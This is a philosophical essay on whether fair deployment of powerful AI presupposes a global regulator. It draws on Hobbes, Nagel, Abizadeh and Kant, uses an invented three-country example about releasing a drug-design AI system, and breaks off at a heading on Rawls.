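# Whether Fair Deployment of Powerful AI Presupposes an Existing Global Regulator

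## What it would mean for fairness to depend on a regulator

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which affect people in every country. No international body has authority over these companies, and philosophers disagree about whether fairness applies without one. Some hold that people who live under no common authority cannot divide benefits and burdens unjustly among themselves. On that view, a company that releases a powerful system on its own terms may be reckless or callous towards foreigners, but it cannot give them less than their fair share, because they have no fair share without a common authority. Others hold that foreigners are already owed fairness, either because they cooperate with the company's country or because its choices affect them.

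Philosophers were asking what might justify economic inequality long before AI, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) recounts, they tended to ask only about people in the same state. Sustained debate about global inequality is some thirty years old. The encyclopedia's *International Justice* describes the awkward position this debate created for liberals in particular. They believe that every person deserves equal moral consideration and that luck cannot justify unequal treatment, yet their theories of justice cover the citizens of a single state, and nobody chooses where to be born. Liberals could resolve this tension by showing that sharing a state affects people in a way that makes them owe fair shares to one another but not to outsiders. If that is right, the lack of a world authority matters a great deal, both for AI and more generally.

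### The terms

Fair deployment means releasing and using a technology on terms that give everyone affected their due share of its benefits, its risks and the decisions about it. The definition leaves open what is due, because theories of justice differ on that. It covers both outcomes and procedure, which *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) treats as separate things to assess. For instance, a company that offers poor countries generous terms without consulting them could do well on outcomes but badly on procedure.

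A global regulator is an international body that can set rules for AI, check compliance and impose consequences on states or firms. A body that only studies AI or makes recommendations is not a regulator in this sense, even if it is influential.

A humanitarian duty is a duty to relieve severe need, owed to everyone, and it sets no standard of fair shares. Nagel (2005), in *The problem of global justice*, accepts such duties but confines socioeconomic justice to fellow members of a state. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that humanitarian duties have a threshold, whereas egalitarian duties are comparative. Someone dying for lack of an antibiotic has a humanitarian claim on those who can easily supply it. That claim lapses once she is safe, even if the supplier has grown a hundred times richer from the same drug. A claim of fairness would also depend on the gap in wealth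 between them. So a philosopher who denies that socioeconomic justice applies across borders can still hold that companies have humanitarian duties abroad.

Justice also differs from legitimacy, which is an institution's right to make rules for others. Sleat (2015) argues in *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought* that liberals tend to conflate the two, and that how just a state is and whether it has the right to rule are separate questions. Some writers, however, define legitimacy as a minimum of justice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes. The distinction is useful for AI because a regulator that every state had properly authorised might still divide a technology's benefits unfairly, and a company might divide them fairly without having the right to decide for anyone. The objection that no company may set terms for the whole world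 is therefore about legitimacy, and it leaves open whether the terms are fair.

### What exists in December 2026

The United Nations has two AI bodies open to all member states, and neither is a regulator. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits them to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It may issue one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with thematic briefs. The United Nations says the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026 and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel can tell governments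 that a system is dangerous, but they remain free to ignore it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of up to two days a year, which the resolution describes as a platform to discuss international cooperation and share practices. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries at the first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and calls the Dialogue "not a negotiating forum". Each session ends with a summary that two co-chairs write on their own account, so no state has to agree to it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, calls the Dialogue the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate, and adds that it does not replace the work of narrower groups such as the G7 and the OECD. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out that the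 Dialogue cannot take binding decisions but can help states form non-binding norms about how they expect one another to behave.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, and the Assembly may then revisit the mandates of both bodies. But nothing in the resolution suggests that either will gain enforcement powers, and states disagree about whether there should be any.

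Other UN activity has not filled the gap. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the mandate of the new AI for Good Global Commission, launched in Geneva in July 2026, as practical rather than regulatory. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) records that the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI in September, but that meeting was a briefing. On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026). Binding law exists in national statutes and in regional instruments such as the European Union's AI Act. At the global level there are still many overlapping initiatives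 and no central body like the World Trade Organization for trade, as Tallberg and colleagues described in 2023.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are made up. A firm in country A has an AI system that designs medicines. Releasing the system would also raise the risk of cyberattack everywhere. The firm can release it at once on its own terms, release it with shared access to the medicines and compensation for the added risk, or withhold it. The figures give each country's net gain or loss compared with no release.

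| What the firm does | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases at once, on its own terms | +60 | +10 | −10 | 60 |
| Releases with shared access and compensation | +35 | +20 | +15 | 70 |
| Withholds the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No body can require any of the three.

The Panel's report lists faster drug discovery among the benefits of AI and help for cybercriminals among its harms, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. Countries also start from unequal positions. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the Panel's finding that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else.

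Shared release produces the largest total and leaves every country better off than no release would. But A gets 25 less from it than from immediate release, and a firm in A makes the choice. B and C have different grounds for complaint about immediate release. It leaves C worse off than if the system had never come out, so C can object to being harmed without relying on any theory of fair shares. B cannot object on that ground, because it gains 10. If B has any complaint, it is the purely comparative one that it gets 10 when it could have had 20, while A gets 60. B is therefore the better test of whether fairness applies across borders.

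The table does not show how rich each country was beforehand, how many people live there, or whether anyone in B or C is in severe need, so equal numbers would not automatically be fair. A humanitarian duty might also apply in C if its loss of 10 came from hospital computers failing, but not if it came from slower banking.

Anyone who takes a position in the debate has to say whether the firm in this case must choose shared release and, if it releases the system at once, whether it wrongs B, C, both or neither.

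### Four things "presuppose" could mean

The claim that fair deployment presupposes a global regulator has at least four meanings. People easily confuse them because the sentence "there can be no fair AI without global rules" can express all four.

1. Without a regulator, no claim of fairness exists. People in B may want more of the medicines, and a humanitarian duty may cover the sick among them, but no share of the system's benefits is theirs by right. The regulator is then an existence condition, something without which a claim of justice does not arise at all.
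2. Claims exist, but their content is unsettled. The firm owes C something for the added risk. Whether it owes 5 or 25, and how to price an attack that may never come, are questions on which honest people will differ, and nobody has the authority to decide between them.
3. The content is settled, but nobody must act on it until others will. All sides accept that shared release is the fair choice. A rival firm, however, is about to release a similar system on its own terms, and the firm in A does not see why it should make the sacrifice alone.
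4. Claims bind now, but nobody can carry them out. The firm has to compensate C and is willing to, but there are no inspectors to measure the risk and no channel through which money would reach the people who bear it.

Meanings (2) to (4) can all be true together. Someone might think C's claim is vague, depends on what rivals do, and would be hard to satisfy. Meaning (1) excludes the other three, because a claim that does not exist has no content to settle and requires nothing of anyone.

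The firm's immediate obligations depend on which meaning is correct. If no claim exists, B has no complaint of unfairness, even if shared release would barely burden A. If the claim exists but its content is unsettled, the firm cannot ignore it, because it still owes something. If the duty binds the firm only when others comply, its excuse lasts only until its rivals agree to comply. And if the difficulty is in fulfilling the claim, the firm must fulfil as much of it as it can.

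The case for building a regulator also depends on which meaning is used. On meanings (2), (3) and (4), people in B and C already have claims that a regulator would specify, secure or deliver, and those claims are a reason to build one. On meaning (1), they have no such claims before a regulator exists, so the reason to build one would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from safety or humanitarian concern.

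### Why trouble carrying out a claim does not cancel it

Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, offers the clearest way to keep these meanings apart. He criticizes an argument that readers of the liberal philosopher John Rawls often make. Rawls held that the primary subject of justice is the basic structure, his term for a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken together. These readers conclude that justice is not global because there is no global basic structure.

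Abizadeh finds two confusions in this argument. The first is between the site of justice, which is the kind of thing its principles govern (such as laws, institutions or individual conduct), and its scope, which is the range of persons who have claims on one another. The argument moves from Rawls's premise about site to a conclusion about scope, so it needs a further step to connect them. That step is usually the claim that justice requires a basic structure. The second confusion is over the word "requires", which can express three different relations.

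An existence condition must hold before any demand of justice arises. For example, nobody can complain of a broken promise unless someone has made a promise. A constitutive condition is part of what justice consists in. If fair deployment includes a say for those affected, then a forum in which B and C have a real voice might be part of fairness, not only a means to it. An instrumental condition is a means to justice, as a police force is a means of recovering stolen goods. Without police, a victim may never get her stolen bicycle back, but the theft is still unjust.

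There is no claim if an existence condition is unmet, but Abizadeh argues that if a constitutive or instrumental condition is unmet, the claim still stands and becomes a demand to meet that condition, provided somebody could.

Rawls's main reason for concentrating on institutions is instrumental. Many separate fair transactions can over time destroy the background conditions that made them fair, and no workable rule for individual buyers and sellers would prevent this. If the firm in A sells licences to hospitals in B for fifteen years, each at a price both sides freely accept, B may end up with no drug industry of its own and no bargaining power, though nobody cheated. Only an institution that monitors the overall pattern of transactions could correct this. This is a good argument for a regulator, but the regulator's purpose would be to keep dealings between A and B fair, which makes sense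 only if fairness between A and B already matters.

The same holds for the missing inspectors. If only an international body could measure the added risk in C and pass on the compensation, then fair deployment is impossible for now, because no such body exists. This argument supports meaning (4). It can't support meaning (1), on which nothing is due, because it assumes that C is owed compensation for the inspectors to work out. The example also shows that the firm can choose shared release even though no body can require it.

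A defender of the original argument may answer that a just global institution is permanently out of reach. Abizadeh thinks this is false, and that it would not help the argument even if it were true. If the means necessary for full justice are unavailable, people must use second-best means to achieve part of it. The firm could license the medicines cheaply in B and pay for better network defences in C without waiting for anyone to calculate the exact sum. Denying C's claim because nobody can satisfy it in full would make fully achieving an ideal a precondition of the ideal, which Abizadeh calls absurd. Barry and Matravers (1998), in *Justice, international*, reply similarly to critics who say that global obligations are too stringent for anyone to ask others to comply with them under present political conditions. They argue that if the critics are right, we should conclude that present conditions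 are incompatible with justice.

This reply has a limit. Abizadeh accepts that feasibility ultimately restricts the scope of justice, so that claims of justice would not apply between two groups if no institution, policy or private act could make their relations any fairer. An argument from practical difficulty could therefore establish meaning (1) if the difficulty were total and permanent, but the absence of a regulator in 2026 is neither.

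The distinction also does not show that meaning (1) is false. It removes only the support that comes from a regulator's usefulness. Abizadeh grants that institutions could be an existence condition if claims of justice arise from coercion or from the deep effect that institutions have on people's prospects, though he argues that both already cross borders. Someone who holds that unfairness requires a common authority has to show that the authority *creates* claims of justice through what it does to the people under it.

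## The view that there is no justice without a common authority

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that authority creates claims of justice. Nagel rebuilt it in 2005 on premises that people who care about equality could accept, and most of the recent debate is about his version.

### Hobbes on common power

Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* describes people living without a power strong enough to restrain them all. Each has reason to fear the others and to strike first, so they live in a state of war. Hobbes concludes that without a common power there is no law, and without law there is no injustice.

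In chapter 15 Hobbes reaches the same conclusion from property. Justice, on a definition that goes back to Roman law, is the constant will to give everyone their own. He thought that nobody has anything of their own until a state settles who owns what, so "where there is no commonwealth, there nothing is unjust" (quoted in Pomona College's *Justice and obligation*). By this reasoning, the firm in country A owns its patented drug designs only because some state's law makes them property, and people in B could own a share only if some law gave them one.

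Hobbes thought agreements could not establish justice without a common power to enforce them. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in chapter 17 of Leviathan. He held that if both sides of an agreement are to act later, it is invalid while either has reason to fear that the other will not perform. Since he defined injustice as breaking a valid agreement, there can be no injustice until some power removes that fear. On this view, if two AI companies promised each other to share access to their medicines, each could drop the promise without injustice once it had good reason to doubt the other.

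Hobbes was less absolute than these lines suggest. In chapter 14 he held that someone who promises a ransom to save his life must pay it, even where there is no state. He also thought that people should keep the laws of nature whenever they can do so safely. Scholars therefore read him in two ways, which Pomona College's *Hobbes on Justice* compares. On one reading, the state's power creates obligations. On the other, obligations exist before the state, which only makes it safe to respect them. Only the first reading makes authority necessary for justice to exist, and Pomona College's seminar notes express doubts about that reading. Its usual defence is that people will not do what they should unless a state forces them, but this assumes that there is already something they should do.

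Hobbes did not call for a world government. He compared rulers to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but he thought they protected their subjects' livelihoods well enough to spare them the misery of individuals living without law. This reasoning is weaker when the release of an AI system in one country raises the risk of cyberattack in all the others. Even so, that danger would give states a reason to create a common authority for their security, and Hobbes's argument provides no reason to create one for the sake of fairness.

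### Why justice might need enforcement

Nagel finds the link between justice and sovereignty hard to deny, but he drops Hobbes's assumption that justice rests on self-interest. He offers two arguments, which Walton (2009), in *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*, usefully separates. One is about enforcement:

1. Every conception of justice, whether it aims at peace or at removing undeserved inequality, depends on large numbers of people acting in coordinated ways over a long time.
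2. Even people who want to live on just terms have neither the motive nor the opportunity to follow such a pattern alone. They need to know that enough others will follow it too, and a few defectors can bring it down.
3. In a large population, only a central authority that makes the rules and has a monopoly of force can give them that confidence.
4. Without a sovereign, therefore, there is no overall system that could be just or unjust. People who care about justice can only stand ready to support just institutions if these become possible.

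The difficulty in the second step is an assurance problem, in which each party would accept fair terms if the others did, but none can be confident that they will. This is a serious obstacle to a worldwide tax on AI profits, for example, because companies could move to countries that refused to collect it. It matters less for cheap medicines, because if the firm in A licenses its drugs at low prices in B, patients there benefit whatever other companies do. The third step is also less secure for AI than for society at large, because only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, and they can watch one another more easily than millions of strangers can.

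Even if every step is right, the argument does not make authority an existence condition, and Nagel does not claim that it does. He points out that cosmopolitans, who hold that principles of justice apply to all persons whatever their state, can also accept that global justice needs a global sovereign. They might even hesitate to call today's world order unjust, but they would still regard the absence of justice as a defect and want institutions to remedy it. In Abizadeh's terms, enforcement would be an instrumental condition of justice. Nagel needs a different argument to show that people in B have no claim to a fair share.

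### Why equality might stop at the border

That argument takes up the puzzle of how liberals can object to the luck of being born to poor parents but not to the luck of being born in a poor country. Nagel thinks that they can do so consistently, for the following reasons:

1. Undeserved inequality is not unjust wherever it occurs. It becomes unjust only within a particular kind of relationship.
2. A state puts its citizens into that relationship. It forces its rules on them and also acts in their name, which makes each of them both a subject of the law and one of its supposed authors.
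3. Because the state expects citizens to uphold its rules, and not merely to give way to force, it must be able to justify to each of them the inequalities that the rules produce.
4. No international body imposes rules on the world's people in the name of them all.
5. Nobody has a duty to enter this relationship with people who are outside it.
6. Claims to social and economic equality therefore hold only among members of the same state.

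For Nagel, the authorship in the second step rests on the state treating its members as participants who share responsibility for what it does. It does not depend on consent or a vote. Most people never chose their country, and Nagel accepts that membership is a matter of luck.

His example of immigration law shows why he thinks a large effect on someone's life is not enough. A country's border policy can determine whether a foreigner spends his life in poverty, but the country does not impose that policy in his name or ask him to uphold it. It therefore owes him no justification for giving his interests less weight than a citizen's. It only has to respect his human rights, which in extreme cases, such as political asylum, may oblige it to let him in.

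The border example also explains why Nagel needs authorship as well as force. Michael Blake, who also limits distributive justice to the state, bases his view on coercion. As Abizadeh reconstructs it, coercion threatens people's autonomy, so a state must justify itself to those it coerces, which includes showing concern for how much worse off some are than others. Abizadeh answers that states coerce foreigners all the time by keeping them out, so if coercion were enough, distributive justice would already extend across borders.

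Justice may not even require force. *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?* returns to a thought experiment in which an internally just state loses its means of enforcing the law but its citizens go on obeying. It is hard to believe that they would then stop owing one another fair shares. If they would not, their claims may rest on what they do together, and people in different countries can also do things together. Blanco Brotons (2020), in *Coercion and the Limits of Justice*, likewise rejects coercion as the test that separates domestic from global justice.

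The logic also has a gap. Abizadeh observes that Blake shows at most that coercion is sufficient for claims of equality, while the conclusion that foreigners have no such claims requires it to be necessary. Nagel's argument has the same gap. Being both subject and author of the law may entitle citizens to equal treatment, but something else might entitle other people to it. Nagel considers deep effects on people's lives, mutual benefit and international trade, and judges that none of them is enough. His conclusion depends heavily on that judgement, yet he finds the choice between his view and cosmopolitanism difficult and says only that his own is probably correct. He also admits that his view is very convenient for people in rich countries, though he adds that this does not make it false.

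### What people owe one another without a world state

Nagel thinks some moral duties apply across borders. Everyone has rights against violence, slavery and coercion, whatever institutions exist. A state can ask others to leave it alone only if it does not harm them. People must also rescue those in extreme need when they can do so without seriously sacrificing their own aims, and they should do something, if they can, to protect foreigners from the worst violations of their rights. It is also wrong to help keep a grossly unjust regime in power.

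Countries may otherwise bargain in their own interest, although they should temper this with humane concern for others. Nagel calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their farmers when the subsidies shut poor countries' products out of the market. He regards agreements between states as "pure" contracts. Inside a country, tax and property law can correct the overall result of private contracts, but no similar system exists for treaties, so nothing guarantees that their outcomes are fair.

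These duties could demand a lot. According to figures Nagel cited in 2005, almost 20% of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, while the 15% in high-income economies averaged $75 a day. He called this a humanitarian disaster whichever theory of justice is right. But the duty to transfer wealth would end once even the poorest societies reached a decent minimum.

In the medicines example, Nagel's view rules out B's comparative complaint about immediate release but allows C to complain of harm. The harm is the 10 that C loses, not the 25 by which it would be better off under shared release. Suppose the firm released the system at once and paid C 10 for the added risk, with nothing lost in the transfer. A would keep 50 of its 60, B would have 10, and C would neither gain nor lose. On Nagel's view, that would be enough if nobody was in severe need, even though A would have five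 times as much as B.

Even C's complaint depends on how it lost. If its drug companies had lost 10 because customers preferred the new medicines, they would have no grievance, just as a shopkeeper has none against a better shop. Cyberattacks are a more plausible case of harm, but criminals carry them out, and the firm only makes them more likely. Nagel's argument does not settle how much of the blame falls on the firm, and it does not cancel the humanitarian claim of anyone in B who would die without the drugs.

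A world state would change this verdict only indirectly. Nagel thinks equality governs the legal framework as a whole and does not require citizens to treat one another equally in private transactions, even within a state. So under a global authority of the right kind, the firm in A would still not owe B an equal share of its profits. But people in B could demand fair rules on patents, taxes and access to AI, and the firm would have to obey them.

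### A ruler who claims no authority

A. J. Julius's "Nagel's Atlas" (2006) attacks the idea that the demands of justice depend on whether a ruler claims to act in his subjects' name. On Nagel's view, a ruler who tells his subjects that the law is theirs and that they have a duty to obey it has to justify the inequalities his laws create. If he drops the pretence and relies on terror, he seems to escape that requirement. Abizadeh calls this perverse, since the closer a tyrant's rule came to slavery, the less open he would be to the charge of injustice.

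Walton illustrates the difficulty with a case he calls Pure Tyranny. A tyrant bans opposition, keeps the people of Country M as serfs and spends lavishly on monuments to himself while they starve. Few people would deny that Country M is unjust, even though its ruler acts only in his own name.

Nagel can condemn the tyrant without appealing to equality, because torture and serfdom violate basic rights and letting people starve breaches a humanitarian duty. But if the tyrant stopped the torture, fed everyone adequately and still kept nearly all the country's wealth, Nagel would need some further ground to call the distribution unjust.

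Nagel offers an answer in a footnote on colonial rule and military occupation, such as the Allied occupation of Germany and Japan. He thinks such regimes do owe justice to their subjects. They claim political authority and expect people to support a system of law that is supposed to serve their interests, so in a broad sense they too rule in their subjects' name. A defender of Nagel can add that practically every real government demands obedience as a duty, which would confine the problem to imaginary cases. Abizadeh replies that however broadly Nagel reads the condition that rulers act in their subjects' name, it must exclude some cases of pure coercion, or it would add nothing to coercion. The rulers in those cases would then owe their subjects no justice because they behaved worse.

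I think the rejoinder succeeds against the claim that speaking in people's name is necessary for justice, but it leaves open whether that role gives citizens a special claim on one another.

Julius's own proposal keeps much of Nagel's starting point. In the comments on Harry's *Nagel's Atlas* (2005), a blog post about the paper, the philosopher Chris Bertram summarises the proposal as saying that duties to redistribute across borders can grow gradually as cross-border cooperative projects develop. Bertram finds something silly in the alternative, on which global justice would not apply at all until the first day of a world state and would then apply in full. Harry adds that the difference matters to individuals now. While states do nothing, the question of whether justice requires someone in a rich country to give up resources for poorer foreigners arises on Julius's view but not on Nagel's,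 though Julius had not answered it.

Nagel had considered a sliding scale of this kind. He compares his relationship to the worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer with his relationship to the New Yorker who irons his shirt. Trade law, currency markets and two legal systems connect him to the first worker. He rejects the idea that this weaker connection creates a weaker duty of equality, because trade rules come from bargaining between governments and he does not see why more bargaining should ever create a duty of equal concern. Walton has a different worry about Julius, who grounds justice in the ways people co-opt one another, or draw others into serving their purposes. According to Walton, Julius has to explain why some kinds of co-option call for justification and others do not, and why pure coercion would not call for it. The second problem is close to the one Julius raised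 for Nagel.

### Whether existing bodies already qualify

Nagel's conclusion also depends on the factual claim that no international body stands to individuals as a state does. He recognises that some of these bodies are powerful. National courts in the European Union apply the rulings of the European Court of Justice, and the Security Council can authorise force. Central bankers agree in the Basel Committee how much capital banks must hold, then apply the standards at home. But he holds that all such bodies act for states or parts of states, which answer to their own citizens. He also regards them as voluntary associations, even where a state would lose a great deal by staying out.

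Walton argues that this answer relies on an unclear idea of authority. If an authority is a body that its citizens have authorised, many dictatorships do not qualify, so justice would not apply within them. If it is a body that claims a right to rule, the tyrant of Country M can escape the demands of justice by making no such claim. Walton finds it more plausible that an authority is any body that enforces rules people cannot avoid. This definition covers the tyrant, but Walton thinks it also covers the World Trade Organization (WTO).

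The WTO is a contestable example because it works through governments, which can withdraw. Still, a patient in B had no more choice about her country's membership than about its criminal law. WTO rules also require members to protect patents on medicines, which affects what she pays. If Walton is right, people in B can already complain that the patent rules are unfair, even though no global body governs the release of AI systems.

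European law is a harder case for Nagel. James Wimberley, commenting on Harry's post, pointed out that the European Union gave him a legal right to live in Spain, and that this right bound Spain's courts and parliament. The Union also has citizens and an elected parliament, so it can claim to act in the name of individuals, yet it is not a state. Nagel thinks that a true European federation would face stronger demands for justice than Europeans are willing to accept, which implies that the Union did not yet face those demands in 2005. If it does now, a body can create claims of justice without being a sovereign state. Those claims would cover AI within Europe but would not help people elsewhere.

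The UN's two AI bodies, which make no rules, do not meet the condition on any of these readings. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel dispute the premise that only a state can meet it, and argue that lesser forms of cooperation already create duties beyond humanitarian ones.

### Escaping fairness by blocking the regulator

If claims to a fair share arise only under a global authority, those who would owe the shares can avoid the obligation by preventing one from being created. If A's government vetoes every proposal for a regulator with real powers, A keeps the extra gain from immediate release and B never acquires a claim to better terms. Nagel recognises this temptation, writing that prosperous countries want stronger global institutions for trade, security and the environment but not the wider obligations that might come with them. He sees the same resistance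 to giving up sovereignty in the United States' refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol on emissions and the International Criminal Court.

His best reply is that A would not be evading anything. People who marry or have children take on obligations, but nobody has a duty to do either, and someone who avoids both does not wrong the family he might have had. In the same way, states may decline to form a political union that would make them owe one another equality.

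Nagel can also say that blocking a regulator is often wrong for other reasons. He holds that people need institutions to carry out large-scale rescues and protect human rights around the world. If a regulator were the only means of preventing AI-assisted attacks on hospitals in C, A's veto could breach duties A already has. A also could not easily support a body for safety alone. Nagel expects any authority strong enough to enforce its decisions to face pressure for democracy and a fair distribution of burdens and benefits.

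One weakness in the comparison with marriage is that a person who stays single normally leaves the other party alone, whereas the firm in A keeps selling medicines to B and adding to the risks in C. Nagel's rule against harm protects C but does nothing for B. Telling B that it has no claim because A has refused to share an authority with it will convince only those who already accept that such claims come from shared authority.

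Mráz (2010), in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, argues that Nagel's own premises rule out the veto. Nagel agrees with Hobbes and Kant that everyone has a duty to leave the state of nature, the condition of people without a government, to secure peace and basic rights. States with no authority above them are in a similar condition. Mráz concludes that the reasons that oblige individuals to form a state also oblige states to form a global authority, to which Nagel's principles of equality would then apply. Nagel replies that people can secure their basic rights more or less locally. That may be true of protection against burglary, but it is much less plausible for attacks that an AI system built in A makes possible in C. Mráz's argument is therefore strongest for dangers that no country can contain by itself.

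Nagel does not expect demands for fairness to produce a global authority. He argues that, historically, rulers have first concentrated power and people have then demanded that they use it justly. The thirteen former colonies would not all have joined the United States without protection for slavery, but the union gave later generations a central power that they could fight to reform. Nagel thinks global justice would most likely develop in the same way, from unjust institutions that the strongest states found tolerable.

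For AI, that suggests a regulator that the leading AI powers design to control dangerous systems and protect their own lead. On Nagel's account, this regulator would at first make the world more unjust, because it would be the first institution able to treat B unfairly in his sense. But it would also give people in B a body they could demand better terms from. Nagel admits that it is often unclear whether anarchy or injustice is worse for a given problem.

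## The view that claims hold provisionally and create a duty to build institutions

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hobbes that people without a common authority live in a lawless condition. But he thought they already have claims on one another, and that these claims are the reason they must create an authority. He set out this view mainly in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797; translated by William Hastie as *Science of Right*). By "right" Kant meant the part of morality that others may enforce. In *The Moral Foundation of Right*, Guyer (2024) describes right as a condition in which each person is as free to pursue ends as is consistent with the same freedom for everyone else. The people in this condition share the earth's finite surface and so cannot avoid one another.

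### Why one party cannot settle the terms

Kant develops the argument through property, and mostly through land:

1. Someone who declares a thing to be his own tells everyone else to leave it alone. They had no such duty before.
2. He can make this demand only on a principle that covers everyone, so he must also leave alone what others declare to be theirs.
3. His will is still only one among many. If it could make law for the rest, they would be subject to his choice, and their freedom would not be equal to his.
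4. Only a common will that includes everyone, and has the power to enforce its laws, can impose such a duty on all.
5. People can therefore fully own things only under a public authority.

Kant thinks a demand is one-sided however many people make it, even if everyone else in the world tells one man to give up his field. An agreement between the firm in country A and the government of B therefore cannot settle what C must accept, and neither could a treaty between the two leading AI powers.

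Good intentions do not change this either. Kant says that even well-disposed people will each do what seems right to them, whatever others think. He gives the example of a man who borrows a cloak in the rain and then has it stolen. By ordinary reasoning, the borrower should bear the loss, but Kant thinks a court would assign it to the lender unless the two had agreed otherwise, because a judge cannot rely on guesses about what they intended. The firm in A and a hospital in C could disagree just as honestly about who should pay for an attack the firm never intended.

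In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) identifies three defects in this condition: nobody has the standing to make rules for the others, nobody can be sure the others will respect their claims, and nobody can give a binding judgement in a dispute. He argues that morality requires public powers to remedy these defects, even though no private person has such powers. All three defects appear in the medicines example. The firm alone decides what C's added risk is worth, it cannot rely on its rivals to offer similar terms, and no tribunal can rule on whether a particular attack used its system.

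### Why the claims are real all the same

Kant distinguishes conclusive rights, which exist only under public law, from provisional rights, which are claims that hold before a common authority exists but are not yet settled or secured. This distinction lets him avoid Hobbes's conclusion, which the fifth step seems to imply.

He gives two main arguments that such rights exist. First, a state guarantees people what is theirs, so something must already be theirs for it to guarantee. Second, if people had not even provisional claims to external things before the state, they would have no duties of right concerning those things, and so no obligation to leave the lawless condition. This second argument reverses Hobbes's argument, because it treats the missing authority as leaving people's claims with a defect that they have a duty to repair.

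Scholars disagree about how much a provisional right demands of others. Kant writes that anyone who disturbs the first occupier of a piece of land wrongs him. Yet he also writes that nobody has to respect other people's possessions unless they guarantee that they will respect his. He says that people who intend to stay in the lawless condition do one another no wrong by fighting, though they do wrong in the highest degree by wanting to stay in it. These passages are easier to reconcile if a provisional right belongs only to someone who is willing to submit his claim to a common authority. Kant says that such a person may rightfully resist those who refuse, because his claim is at least compatible with founding that authority.

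The firm's own rights are provisional too. Kant thought that even land ownership would remain provisional until the contract behind it extended to the whole human race. Messina, in *Political Obligations and Provisional Rights*, reads him as holding that rights to external things are only ever provisional in our world. If so, the firm cannot treat its exclusive control of the system as settled while dismissing the claims of people in B and C as speculative.

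### The duty to enter a common condition

Kant concludes that people who cannot avoid living side by side must together enter a condition in which public law determines what belongs to each. He calls this a postulate, and Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, emphasise that he means a postulate of practical reason. People can therefore recognise that they need public law without first experiencing violence.

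The duty depends on contact that people cannot escape. Kant remarks that people keep meeting because the earth is a globe. On an infinite plain, they could have scattered and never needed to form a community. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, trans. Ian Johnston, 2012), he adds that people everywhere now feel a violation of right in any one place. The risk of cyberattack is a clearer case than any he knew, because C cannot avoid it by declining to buy the firm's medicines. B faces the same risk, even though the medicines benefit it more than the risk harms it.

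Kant and Nagel both compare political union to marriage, but they draw opposite conclusions. Kant says that no law commands anyone to marry, but that all who come into relations of right with one another, even involuntarily, ought to enter a lawful condition.

On Kant's view, claims across borders can exist without a regulator. C already has a claim against the firm, but nobody has the authority to settle what it requires or the power to enforce it.

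### Why Kant stopped at a federation

This reasoning seems to imply that states should found a world state. Kant draws this conclusion in *On Perpetual Peace*, where he argues that the only rational way for states to leave lawlessness is to accept public, coercive laws in a growing "state of nations" that would eventually include every people. But he then settles for a voluntary alliance to prevent war, which he calls a "negative surrogate" for a world republic.

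The *Science of Right* describes this alliance as a permanent congress. Any neighbouring state may join, and the members may dissolve it at any time, unlike the United States, whose constitution makes the union indissoluble. The congress would settle its members' disputes by something like a legal process, without interfering in their internal affairs. Kant's model was the assembly of the States General at The Hague in the first half of the eighteenth century, where most European courts brought their complaints about one another's hostilities.

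Kant gave several reasons for stopping short of a world republic. States do not want one. They already have lawful constitutions, so others may not force them under a wider one. Many peoples under one legislature would become a single people, while the law of nations presupposes separate ones. He also feared that a universal monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, because he thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows. Rawls followed him in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil conflict.

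Interpreters disagree about whether this is consistent. If only a common will with the power to enforce its laws can make claims conclusive, an alliance that members may leave cannot do so. Jürgen Habermas pressed this objection in "Kant's Idea of Perpetual Peace" (1997), arguing that a federation meant to be permanent cannot rest only on each government's moral commitment to it. Pauline Kleingeld, in "Approaching Perpetual Peace" (2004), defends Kant by treating the voluntary league as a first step toward the ideal of a federation with coercive powers. Kant's text gives her some support, because he calls perpetual peace unachievable but makes it a duty to keep approaching it. Ellis (2005) gives the provisional stage even more importance, and reads Kant's idea of provisional right as applying to existing institutions and practices that leave progress possible. On that reading, a federation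 that members may leave could be legitimate as long as it did not block something better.

For AI, a congress of the kind Kant proposed would fall between existing institutions and a global regulator. It would settle disputes, which the UN's Global Dialogue does not do, but it could not impose consequences on a member that chose to leave. Kant's fear of despotism applies less directly to a body that governs only AI than to a world government. It still applies, though, because a body that controlled the most capable AI systems might need little territory or staff to dominate others.

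### Rawls's natural duty of justice

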